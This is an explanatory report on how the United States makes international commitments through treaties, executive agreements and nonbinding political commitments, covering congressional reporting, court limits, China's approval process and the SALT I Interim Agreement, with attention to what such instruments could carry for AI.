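# Executive agreements and informal understandings as routes around treaty ratification, and what they can carry for AI

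## What separates a treaty, an executive agreement and an informal understanding?

The United States makes most of its commitments to other governments through executive agreements and informal understandings. Neither goes through the two-thirds Senate vote that the US Constitution requires for treaties. Presidents have used them to settle financial claims, end US participation in a war, limit nuclear missiles and set targets for greenhouse gas emissions. Since 2024, US and Chinese leaders have also used informal understandings for artificial intelligence (AI).

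Executive agreements and informal understandings are attractive partly because they avoid the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the Senate. If all 100 senators are present, 34 can block a treaty. An act of Congress needs only ordinary majorities in the House and Senate, and a joint statement at the end of a summit needs no vote. In 2015, a House committee asked John Kerry, then secretary of state, why the Obama administration had not made its nuclear deal with Iran a treaty. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) quotes his reply that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible" and that "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

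### The four instruments

An Article II treaty is named after the article of the Constitution that sets out the procedure for making it. The president's officials negotiate and sign the text, the president sends it to the Senate, and two thirds of the senators present must consent. The president then ratifies the treaty, which means formally declaring that the United States accepts the obligation. The Senate only gives or withholds consent, although people often say it ratifies treaties, and it can attach conditions to its consent. *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Mulligan 2023), explains that the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting those conditions, so US obligations may be narrower after the Senate's vote than they were at signature.

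An executive agreement binds the United States in international law without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Lawyers classify these agreements by the source of the president's authority to make them.

A congressional-executive agreement gets its authority from ordinary legislation, which both houses pass by simple majority. Congress can legislate in advance, as it did in 1792 when it authorised the postmaster general to arrange the exchange of mail with foreign post offices. It can also approve a text the president has already signed, as it did with the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. Advance authority removes the need for a later vote but covers only the subjects Congress had in mind.

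A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the power to recognise foreign governments. Most commentators think it can cover only matters within those powers. Mulligan's examples include the Litvinov Assignment of 1933, in which the Soviet Union transferred to the United States its claims to certain assets, and the 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War. Other executive agreements rest on an earlier treaty. For example, a treaty that allows US bases in a foreign country often requires further agreements about the personnel who serve there.

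A political commitment is a promise that governments do not intend to be binding under international law. It may be a signed memorandum, a joint statement or a few spoken sentences. The standard example of an ambitious one is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made promises about borders, human rights and economic cooperation. Bradley and his co-authors call such promises nonbinding agreements, and diplomats once called them gentlemen's agreements.

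### Binding abroad, approved at home

Much of the confusion about these instruments comes from conflating whether a text binds the state in international law with who had to approve it at home. The word "treaty" adds to the confusion because it means different things in international law and US law. Kirgis (1997), in *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, noted confusion in the media about this difference. In international law, a treaty is any agreement between states that they intend to have legal effect, whatever its title. In US law, the word usually refers only to agreements that have gone through the Senate. A sole executive agreement, which no legislator has voted on, is therefore still a treaty under international law.

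| Instrument | Binding in international law? | Approval needed outside the executive branch | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Yes | Two thirds of senators present | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Yes | Ordinary majorities of both houses, before or after signature | North American Free Trade Agreement, 1992 |
| Sole executive agreement | Yes | None | Litvinov Assignment, 1933 |
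| Political commitment | No | None | Helsinki Accords, 1975 |

The legal consequences depend on the second column. A state that breaks a binding agreement is responsible for the violation and may owe reparations, and the injured state may take countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful. International law also limits how a state may withdraw from a binding agreement. None of these rules apply to a political commitment, although a government that abandons one may still damage its reputation or lose the other side's cooperation.

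Congress can give a political commitment domestic force without changing its international status. It did this in the Clean Diamond Trade Act, which implemented the Kimberley Process, a nonbinding certification scheme meant to keep conflict diamonds out of the global supply chain. A single document can also contain both binding and nonbinding promises. The Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement on climate change as an executive agreement, but the negotiators had drafted its central pledge, to cut emissions, so that it would not be binding.

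Two cases that often come up in discussions of AI belong in different rows of the table. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which limited US and Soviet strategic offensive arms for five years, was a congressional-executive agreement that bound both states and that Congress approved. The 2024 statement in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that a person, not an AI system, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons was a political commitment. It bound neither state, and Congress did not vote on it.

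### What the wording shows

Drafters signal whether a promise is legally binding mainly through their verbs. The State Department advises negotiators to keep "shall", "agree" and "undertake" out of nonbinding documents and to write "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. If two governments want to warn each other of serious accidents, a binding text might read "The Parties shall notify each other within 24 hours", while a nonbinding political commitment might read "The participants intend to notify each other within 24 hours."

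Such edits can be quick. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told the three professors that his agency emails a draft to the State Department, which approves it or perhaps asks to change "shall" to "intend to". Similar wording mattered in the Paris Agreement. Its emissions pledge uses "should" where a binding clause would use "shall", and the administration relied partly on that word to justify joining without a vote in Congress.

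Verbs, however, are often poor evidence of whether an agreement is binding. Bradley and colleagues found "shall" in 45% of the formal nonbinding agreements they had collected, and even in 31% of those with an express statement that they were nonbinding. Among joint statements, 84% used "will", another word on the department's list. A plain sentence disclaiming legal obligation is a much safer sign than the verb. Titles are not conclusive either. Joint statements are usually political commitments, but the executive branch treated a 2012 joint statement with Afghanistan as binding and reported it to Congress as such.

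When a text does not state its legal status, lawyers disagree about how to classify it. In US practice, classification depends on what the parties intended, as shown by the language, the circumstances and the explanations they gave. A rival approach relies on the text, subject and context, and sets aside other evidence of a government's intent. State Department regulations, as Mulligan described them in July 2023, presumed that international law governs an agreement unless the text provides otherwise. Only "clear evidence" of a different intention could overcome that presumption.

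Governments sometimes disagree about whether an agreement between them is binding. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal as nonbinding, while Iran insisted that it was binding. In the 1990s the United States considered certain defence memoranda binding, while Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom regarded them as political commitments. The State Department told a senator that a 2019 migration agreement with Mexico was binding, but according to a US government lawyer, Mexico disagrees. A brief understanding between rivals is at least as open to dispute as those signed memoranda between close allies, unless the parties state whether it is binding.

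### How many commitments take each form

According to Mulligan, commentators estimate that more than 90% of US international agreements have been executive agreements. Bradley and his co-authors compile figures for five presidents.

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate | Executive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | About 23 a year | 257 a year |
| George W. Bush | About 12 a year | 230 a year |
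| Barack Obama | About 5 a year | 148 a year |
| Donald Trump, first term | 5 in three and a half years | Between 68 and 108 a year |
| Joe Biden, to the end of 2022 | 3 in total | 75 in 2021 and 62 in 2022 |

The number of treaties has clearly fallen. The number of executive agreements has probably fallen too, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. The figures for Clinton, Bush and Obama come from a political scientist's count, and the later ones come from a State Department series that, until the law changed in 2023, had to include only the agreements the department thought important enough to publish. The totals also don't separate executive agreements that rested on an act of Congress from those that rested on the president's powers alone.

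Nobody had counted nonbinding agreements, because no law required officials to collect them. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway built two databases. The first holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. The second holds more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements, which look much like binding ones, with numbered articles and often a termination clause. To find the formal agreements, the researchers examined 82 agencies and offices, only 11 of which had substantial collections online. They also filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security.

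The researchers then compared their yearly totals of nonbinding agreements with the binding agreements that the State Department had reported to Congress from 1989 to 2016. Nonbinding agreements rose as binding ones declined, and the rise was faster from the late 2000s. By the end of the period, nonbinding agreements were beginning to outnumber binding ones, even though the researchers had found only some of the nonbinding ones.

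Part of that upward trend may reflect better record-keeping, because agencies' older records are less complete and fewer of them have been digitised. A spike in 2013 came from three agencies, and the researchers could not find its cause. But nearly all the officials they interviewed said their agencies were relying more on nonbinding agreements, and respondents in other countries, with one exception, described the same shift at home. The rise therefore looks real, but its rate is uncertain.

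Most of the documents also cover matters far more routine than summit diplomacy. Regulatory cooperation appears in 57% of the formal agreements and the exchange of information in 53%. A typical one might commit US and Canadian agencies to work together against alcohol and tobacco smuggling. Either agency can stop cooperating if the other fails to perform, so regulators' frequent use of the form is weak evidence that it would hold between nuclear rivals.

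The data are thinnest on security commitments. A government lawyer told the researchers that the Defense Department alone concludes "many hundreds and hundreds" of nonbinding agreements a year. The department had identified 6,000 documents that might answer their request but had released only several hundred when they published. The databases also leave out spoken promises and any understanding without a joint text. In 2015, for example, Presidents Obama and Xi reached an understanding on cybersecurity, which the White House announced in a fact sheet and Beijing in a readout (a government's own account of a meeting). The researchers did not count those announcements as a joint statement, and the underlying agreement was still undisclosed when they wrote.

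Later counts should be better for civilian matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, Congress in 2022 amended the Case-Zablocki Act, the 1972 statute under which the secretary of state reports executive agreements. The secretary must now also submit "qualifying non-binding instruments" and describe the legal authority behind each. These are instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or that the senior members of the two foreign affairs committees request in writing. The Government Accountability Office says the change took effect on 19 September 2023 and argues that written procedures would help the State Department meet its 120-day deadline for publication. Congress exempted nonbinding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces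 or the intelligence agencies, so a military understanding about AI could still go unreported.

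## What may a US president promise without Congress?

A US president can make a political commitment on almost any subject without asking Congress. The president needs legal authority to do more, such as bind the United States in international law, spend public money or change what people and companies at home may do. That authority can come from an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution, which include commanding the armed forces and receiving foreign ambassadors.

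The Constitution does not mention executive agreements, but presidents have made them since early in US history. The State Department counted 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989 (cited in Bradley 2024, *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*). Most executive agreements have rested on statutes, so Congress had usually agreed to them in some form.

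Congress can attach conditions to the authority it gives. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, requires the administration to submit civil nuclear agreements for review. President Trump submitted one with Saudi Arabia in August 2026. According to AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026), it can take effect without a vote unless Congress passes a joint resolution rejecting it within 90 days in session. The president can veto such a resolution, so opponents may need two thirds of both houses to block the agreement, whereas an Article II treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate.

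### What the Supreme Court has allowed

Four Supreme Court cases mark the limits of what a president can do alone. The first, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), concerned a domestic action rather than an international agreement. In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court held by six votes to three that he could not, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. Justice Robert Jackson added a test that lawyers still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

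*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) applied that test to an executive agreement. In January 1981 Iran released 52 American hostages, and in return the United States agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that said Iran owed it more than $3 million, objected, but the Court upheld the agreement. A statute on economic emergencies let the president transfer frozen Iranian assets. No statute expressly let him suspend the lawsuits, but Congress had long accepted that presidents settled such claims by executive agreement. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and did not give presidents unlimited power to settle claims.

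An executive agreement can also override state law. In 2000 the Clinton administration signed an agreement with Germany on a foundation to compensate victims of the Nazis, and promised to discourage lawsuits and state measures that might undermine the foundation. California had passed a law requiring insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down the California law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's policy. This ruling is the most favorable to presidents of the four, because the agreement did not say that it displaced state law.

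In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled against the president. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death without telling him that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international obligation to follow the ruling, but held that this obligation was not automatically law in US courts and that the president could not make it so on his own. Texas executed Medellín later that year.

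Presidents therefore have their firmest support when they settle claims between countries, a practice some two centuries old. No comparable practice exists for AI, so a president who relied on an AI agreement alone to override a state law or restrict a company would be in a much weaker position than the presidents whose agreements prevailed in *Dames & Moore* and *Garamendi*.

### Why a promise abroad does not bind a company at home

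An international promise binds the governments that make it. If the United States and China agreed that no company would train an AI model above a certain size, a US company could still lawfully train one unless a statute, regulation or contract prevented it.

This can be true even of a ratified treaty. According to an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, reproduced by the Medical and Public Health Law Site, a treaty creates obligations between countries and may also contain a rule that US courts can enforce. Lawyers call a treaty "self-executing" when courts can enforce it without further legislation. The Senate had consented to the treaties in *Medellín*, but they did not make the international court's ruling enforceable in this way.

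To control a company, then, a president needs some authority besides the promise. Laws Congress has already passed on exports and economic emergencies might support particular AI commitments. The government can also write conditions into its contracts, or a company can agree to cooperate. Without any of these, a company could challenge the president's order on much the same grounds as the steelmakers in *Youngstown*.

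A political commitment creates neither an international obligation nor a domestic rule, so a court would have no legal duty to enforce if the president abandoned it. A court could enforce a statute or regulation that the government had adopted to carry out the promise, such as the US law implementing the diamond certification scheme. That domestic law would remain in place until the government changed it, even if the international promise had collapsed.

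*Garamendi* could support an argument that a nonbinding promise could displace a conflicting state law on AI, since the Court relied on the president's policy as well as the text of the agreement. *Medellín* makes this argument difficult because the Court treated the earlier cases as involving a narrow set of circumstances, the settlement of civil claims.

### How the State Department chooses a form

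When an agency wants to make a binding agreement, it must follow the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 State Department circular. The rules are in the department's Foreign Affairs Manual and in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). The agency sends the department a draft or summary of the agreement, a detailed account of the legal authority for it, and information about any money involved. The agency may not start negotiating or sign until the consultation is over. The department aims to respond within 30 days in most cases.

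The procedure also helps officials decide whether an agreement should go to the Senate as a treaty. The manual tells them to consider eight factors:

- how far the agreement involves commitments or risks for the whole country;
- whether it is meant to affect state laws;
- whether it can take effect without new legislation;
- how the United States has handled similar agreements;
- what form Congress prefers;
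- how formal the agreement should be;
- how long it will last and how quickly the government needs it;
- how other countries usually handle similar agreements.

The manual does not assign weights to these factors, so officials have considerable discretion. A long-term limit on advanced AI would involve national risks and might need new legislation, both of which point towards a treaty or an act of Congress. A temporary arrangement for exchanging warnings about accidents would be easier to justify as an executive agreement, especially if the government needed it quickly.

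Circular 175 applies only to binding agreements. An agency does not need the State Department's authorisation to conclude a nonbinding one, although the regulations advise it to consult the department early where appropriate. Officials who choose a nonbinding agreement can therefore avoid both the government's main internal legal review and a vote in Congress.

### The statute on arms control

Disarmament is the one subject that Congress has restricted directly. Since 1961 the Arms Control and Disarmament Act has limited how the government can commit to it. The current text, 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b), requires an Article II treaty or further legislation for any action under an act of Congress that would "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments". Congress approved the SALT I Interim Agreement by legislation.

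The rule originally covered any obligation to disarm or to reduce or limit forces or armaments. In 1994 Congress added the words "in a militarily significant manner", so minor limits no longer need a treaty or a new law. The provision does not explain how to tell which limits are significant.

The executive branch has a good textual argument that political commitments fall outside the statute, because a promise that is not legally binding does not "obligate" the United States in the usual legal sense. The Carter administration took this approach in 1977, when it declared that the United States intended to keep within the SALT I limits after the agreement expired, and treated the declaration as nonbinding. The statute also refers to action taken under "this chapter or any other Act", so it arguably does not cover a promise based solely on the president's constitutional powers.

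The opposing argument is that the statute was meant to give Congress a say before the United States gave up military strength, and a president who dismantles weapons under a nonbinding deal still gives up that strength. On this view, an administration should not be able to avoid the rule by replacing "shall" with "intends to". This is a serious objection to the policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "obligate". A court that followed the text closely would probably accept the executive branch's reading.

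It is less clear how the statute would apply to a binding agreement on AI. One could read "armaments" to mean only weapons and their components. A commercial model that a company sells to hospitals and law firms is not a weapon, and the company is not part of the armed forces. Section 2576, a nearby provision, supports this reading because it lists "armaments" separately from "technology with potential military application", which suggests that Congress used the broader phrase when it meant technology in general.

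On the broader reading, AI can be an armament, or at least part of one. The Act defines arms control to include the limitation of "armaments of all kinds", and an autonomous drone is a weapon. Software that identifies targets may be as important to the drone as its explosives. Section 2576 also supports this reading, because it treats technology with potential military application as relevant to arms control. An agreement could also limit the armed forces by restricting how they use AI, even if the software were not an armament.

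Both readings are plausible, and the answer probably depends on what the agreement restricts. A binding ban on autonomous weapons would very likely need a treaty or an act of Congress. A limit on training commercial models probably would not, unless it also deprived the armed forces of important systems. A promise to maintain human control of nuclear launch is less clear, because it restricts what the armed forces may do, but the restriction may not be militarily significant if they already keep a person in charge.

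A congressional-executive agreement would satisfy the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel opinion concludes that Congress may even authorise the president to make substantial changes to US obligations under an existing arms control treaty. Such an agreement could be the most practical route to binding commitments on military AI for a president with majorities in both houses but fewer than 67 votes in the Senate.

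### What the administration must report

On most other subjects, Congress has asked to be told about agreements rather than to vote on them. It passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 after a Senate subcommittee discovered military assistance and base agreements that the executive branch had made without Congress's knowledge. The act did not originally cover political commitments. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that State Department regulations excluded nonbinding commitments, as well as arrangements that were too vague or trivial.

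The amended act, now in the U.S. Code as *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, sets the same timetable for binding agreements and the nonbinding instruments it covers. An agency has 15 days to send the State Department the text and an explanation of its legal authority. Every month the department must report the previous month's agreements and instruments to the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees. It reports each one after signature or conclusion and again when it takes effect. For example, an instrument concluded on 4 November should reach Congress by the end of December, when it may already be in effect. Congress does not have to approve it.

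Under the regulations, officials deciding whether a nonbinding instrument is significant enough to report consider whether it matters to relations with another country, affects Americans' rights, changes state laws, costs money, creates a new risk for the whole nation, or interests Congress or the public. A US–Chinese understanding on AI would meet several of these criteria.

As an exception for summit diplomacy, the State Department will usually not submit a document to Congress under this test if it records the general outcomes of a senior-level meeting and officials publish it within 30 days. The public can read the text, but the department does not have to explain its legal authority as it would in a formal report. The senior members of the two foreign affairs committees can still request the document, which gives the minority party a way to get information even when it cannot win a vote.

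Such a request cannot cover the nonbinding defence and intelligence instruments that the act exempts. The department must still report binding agreements, even classified ones, but it can put the classified material in a separate annex.

Whether the act covers a spoken promise depends mainly on whether the parties meant it to be legally binding. If they did, and the promise is specific and significant enough, the agency must write it down and report it. The act has no matching requirement for nonbinding spoken promises. The regulations use the term "oral agreement" in the passage on identifying binding agreements, but not in the corresponding passage on nonbinding instruments. The second passage does include any "undertaking", so one could argue that a spoken promise counts. But the act requires the department to submit a text, and an unwritten promise has none, so a private assurance between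 two presidents could easily go unreported.

Under the regulations, a truly unilateral promise is not an international agreement, but officials should check whether it is part of a larger deal. Two governments that publish separate AI policies on the same day may therefore have made an agreement, depending on what they said to each other beforehand.

### How well the reporting works

Bradley, Hathaway and Goldsmith studied executive agreements from early 1989 to early 2017, before the amendment, and found that reports to Congress were late and incomplete. Bradley recounts that they also found the executive branch's claims of legal authority were often debatable and sometimes highly doubtful. The State Department had not published most of the agreements.

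The first official audit under the new rules also found late and incomplete reports. The Government Accountability Office's *International Commitments* (2026) examined reports from October 2023 to March 2025. It found that the State Department had reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late, by an average of more than two monthly reporting cycles. The department reported 25% of political commitments late, compared with 30% of binding agreements.

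The gap was larger for publication. GAO estimated that the department published 78% of nonbinding instruments within the 120-day deadline, but only 38% of binding agreements. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, counts 88 nonbinding instruments among the 311 documents.

These figures measure how quickly the State Department handled the documents it received, not how many it missed. GAO did not look for unreported agreements, and it left classified ones out of its analysis. It found that the department had no reliable way to know whether agencies had sent everything. The department rejected GAO's recommendation that it ask agencies to confirm periodically that they had, calling the request unreasonable.

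The department also gave little explanation of legal authority. For nonbinding instruments, it stated in a standard paragraph that the president's Article II powers over diplomacy were sufficient. It did not ask agencies which laws they had relied on, even though its regulations required them to explain. Congress therefore received the text of a promise without learning whether the agency had statutory power to carry it out.

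Compliance has probably worsened since the audit period. Hollis, a former State Department treaty lawyer, says the second Trump administration has repeatedly ignored the act. The website Lawfare sued the State Department in March 2026. CREW (2026), the watchdog group representing Lawfare, lists unpublished agreements on deportations to Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, as well as defence and investment deals with Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Anderson (2026) says in *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* that the case also covers nonbinding instruments.

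On 31 August 2026 a federal court in Washington rejected most of the government's motion to dismiss the case. CREW says the court agreed that withholding the agreements likely violates the law. The case can now proceed, but the government could still win, and even a victory for Lawfare might only secure publication. Under the regulations, failure to follow the reporting rules does not invalidate an agreement or change the status of a nonbinding instrument.

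A deal with Iran in June 2026 showed how little the Case-Zablocki Act helps Congress while events are unfolding. Trump announced a memorandum of understanding that would extend a ceasefire by 60 days. Two days later, according to Japan Today's *Lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal*, Congress still had no text, and the Republican leader in the Senate said his members were pressing for it. The act would have given the State Department until the end of July to report a deal concluded in June, and much of the 60-day period would have passed by then.

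Congress can set shorter deadlines for subjects it considers especially important. A 2015 law requires the president to submit nuclear agreements with Iran within five days and gives Congress 30 days to vote on a resolution of disapproval. But The Spokesman-Review's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* reported that the memorandum had left the nuclear programme for later talks. By mid-July the administration had reported the memorandum to Congress, though Hollis says it was unclear which of the two laws the administration was following.

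### Do nonbinding deals evade the Constitution?

The reporting rules leave open the more basic question of whether a president should be able to make major promises without a vote. In *"Political" Commitments and the Constitution* (2009), Duncan Hollis and Joshua Newcomer argued that political commitments can serve many of the same purposes as treaties, so the president's power to make them should have limits. They thought Congress should know about these commitments and have some control over them, but they did not want every joint statement to go to the Senate.

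Hathaway and her co-authors have focused on secrecy. They wrote that the reporting laws left a potentially large loophole by excluding nonbinding agreements, and Congress partly closed it in 2022. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the amended law "only the starting point" and said it did not replace consultation. A critic at the Cato Institute (2026) goes further, arguing that "transparency is not the same as consent."

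The executive branch sees nonbinding agreements as an ordinary part of diplomacy. In its standard explanation to Congress, which GAO reproduces, it says that the president may communicate with foreign governments and decide what form diplomacy takes. Michael Ramsey gives this view some academic support in *Evading the Treaty Power?* (2016), arguing that presidents generally have the power to make truly nonbinding agreements. Unlike a treaty, such an agreement leaves the United States legally free to change course.

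The executive branch's position is persuasive on routine matters, since presidents could hardly conduct diplomacy if every promise to hold another meeting needed a vote. But the legal freedom to leave a deal is worth less if the United States has already dismantled equipment or given away sensitive information, which a later president cannot easily undo. The objection to bypassing Congress is also stronger when an administration chooses a nonbinding form because it expects to lose a vote, as Kerry's explanation of the 2015 Iran deal suggested the Obama administration had done.

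Courts are unlikely to settle this question. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court made it hard for individual members of Congress to sue over a general loss of legislative power. Opponents of a political commitment therefore usually have to use political means, such as withholding funding or passing legislation.

### How China approves agreements

China also distinguishes between major treaties and less formal agreements, but its leaders face no independent vote like the one in the US Senate. Under the Chinese constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The committee has about 175 members and normally meets every two months, while the full congress of nearly 3,000 deputies meets once a year.

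Under China's 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, agreements that need the committee's approval include political treaties such as those on peace and friendship, agreements on territory and borders, agreements on extradition and judicial assistance, and agreements that conflict with Chinese law. The committee must also approve any agreement whose parties have made ratification a condition. Some other agreements need approval only from the State Council, China's cabinet, and more routine ones need neither body's approval. The law does not require ratification of nonbinding statements.

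A binding AI treaty with the United States would probably go to the Standing Committee, either because it was a political treaty or because its text required ratification. A technical agreement on sharing information about accidents might need only the State Council's approval, and a joint statement would need no formal vote.

The committee decides by a simple majority of its members, a lower threshold than the Senate's. The main difference, though, is that the Communist Party leadership controls the legislature and settles major questions of foreign policy before a treaty reaches it, so Xi does not have to worry that the committee will reject an agreement he has negotiated. When China delays ratification, the leadership is usually responsible. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and sent it to the legislature but has not ratified it, and many outside analysts think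 it is waiting for the United States to ratify first.

Chinese leaders have little need for an informal understanding to get around their own legislature, but they may still prefer one because it is quick to conclude, easy to abandon or vague enough to suit both sides.

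## How was the SALT I Interim Agreement approved without a two-thirds vote?

The SALT I Interim Agreement did not need a two-thirds vote because President Richard Nixon asked both houses of Congress to approve it by ordinary legislation. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers in the United States and the Soviet Union for five years. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against such missiles. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate for the usual two-thirds vote.

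### Why there were two agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted different things from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to Lang (2017) in *SMDC History*, Kenneth Rush, the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the Soviets had worried most about missile defences while the Americans had wanted to limit offensive missiles.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, met the Soviet ambassador on 9 January 1971 without telling senior US security officials, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control*. He proposed a compromise in which the United States would accept a deal on defences if the Soviets promised to keep working on offensive limits. There would be a freeze on new launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) until the two countries had a formal agreement on offensive weapons.

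Secretary of State William Rogers explained the choice of legal forms in a letter to Nixon (State Department, 1972). He recommended sending the ABM Treaty, which had no expiry date, to the Senate. He described the Interim Agreement as limited in scope and time, meant to hold launcher numbers steady until the two countries could negotiate a fuller treaty. He therefore recommended a joint resolution, which is a form of legislation. Under the arms control statute of 1961, Nixon could not accept the agreement on his own.

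The Interim Agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did. Enough senators to block the treaty could therefore have stopped both agreements.

Both governments promised to observe the limits before any legislator had voted on them. The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, offered to observe them from the date of signature. The US delegation accepted, on the understanding that either side could end the arrangement by announcing that it would not proceed with approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces this exchange alongside the agreement. Under the arrangement, the United States could not continue building a missile defence site in Montana that the ABM Treaty would prohibit.

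### What the agreement froze and what it left out

The Interim Agreement froze each side roughly where it stood, which left the Soviet Union with more launchers. Its first article prohibits new construction of fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 but does not list how many each side already had. Those figures come from Rogers's letter, and the Soviet figure is an American estimate. The submarine ceilings are in a protocol to the agreement.

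| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers before any replacements | 656 | 740 |
| Maximum submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Either country could exceed its starting number of submarine launchers if it retired an equal number of older launchers. To reach 950, the Soviet Union had to retire 210 and begin dismantling them by the time its 741st submarine launcher went on sea trials. These swaps left the combined totals unchanged, at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

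The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States led in both, and Rogers assured Nixon that it could keep converting its launchers for Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles, which each carried several warheads. *SALT II*, a history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, says that the higher Soviet launcher numbers compensated for American advantages in warheads and accuracy.

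The United States stated its own position on some points the negotiators could not settle. It dropped its demand for a ban on mobile land-based ICBMs but declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. It also announced its own definition of a "heavy" missile because the Soviets would not accept a common definition. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missiles it replaced. American officials objected, but the Soviets had never accepted the American definition.

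Neither country could send inspectors to check the other's launchers. Each relied on "national technical means of verification", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal anything from them. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that intensive research had gone into methods that did not require entering the other country. These methods suited launchers because a satellite can photograph a silo during the months it takes to build, though it cannot show how many warheads are inside a finished missile.

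Even a silo's purpose could be unclear. The United States detected new silos at Soviet missile fields, and the Soviet Union said they were for launch control. The two governments could take such questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the ABM Treaty created. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists these silos among alleged Soviet breaches and argues that the Soviets had left some terms undefined to protect weapons they were developing.

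### How Congress voted

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously in July 1972. N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Changes in Pact Text* reported that the committee first removed language praising Nixon. The later votes are listed below. The figures come from Lang, a Senate list of *Cloture Motions* and a roll-call database that includes Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*.

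| Date in 1972 | Chamber | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Senate | Consent to the ABM Treaty | 88–2 | Lang |
| 18 August | House | Approve the Interim Agreement | 330–7 | Voteview |
| 14 September | Senate | End debate on the Interim Agreement | 76–15 | *Cloture Motions* |
| 14 September | Senate | Add the Jackson amendment | 56–35 | Voteview |
| 14 September | Senate | Approve the Interim Agreement as amended | 88–2 | Voteview |
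| 25 September | House | Accept the Senate's changes | 308–4 | Voteview |

Only two senators, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama, opposed the ABM Treaty, which they thought immoral because it gave up a means of defending Americans from nuclear attack. The Senate's final vote on the Interim Agreement was just as lopsided. Nixon would almost certainly have won two thirds for it as a treaty, so its approval did not depend on the lower threshold for a joint resolution.

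The joint resolution also needed a supermajority to reach a final vote. Senator Hugh Scott, the Republican leader, told reporters that the Jackson amendment was preventing senators from agreeing on a timetable, according to a transcript at the Ford Library. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, then filed a motion to end debate, which at the time required two thirds of the senators voting. The threshold is now usually 60 of the 100 senators, so a president who chooses a joint resolution today should expect to need that many votes unless Congress has created a faster procedure for that subject.

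Congress also used the resolution, Public Law 92-448 (1972), to endorse parts of a separate declaration on US–Soviet relations that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow, including a passage on security interests and "the principle of equality". Nixon signed the resolution on 30 September. Three days later, the two governments exchanged notices of acceptance and the Interim Agreement took effect.

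### What the Jackson amendment demanded

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state who favoured large defence budgets, objected to the Soviet lead in launchers. His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The amendment did not change the ceilings in the Interim Agreement.

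The administration argued that American bombers, multiple warheads and better technology made up for the Soviets' larger number of launchers. Jackson replied that "you cannot freeze technology", meaning that the Soviets could catch up while keeping their extra launchers.

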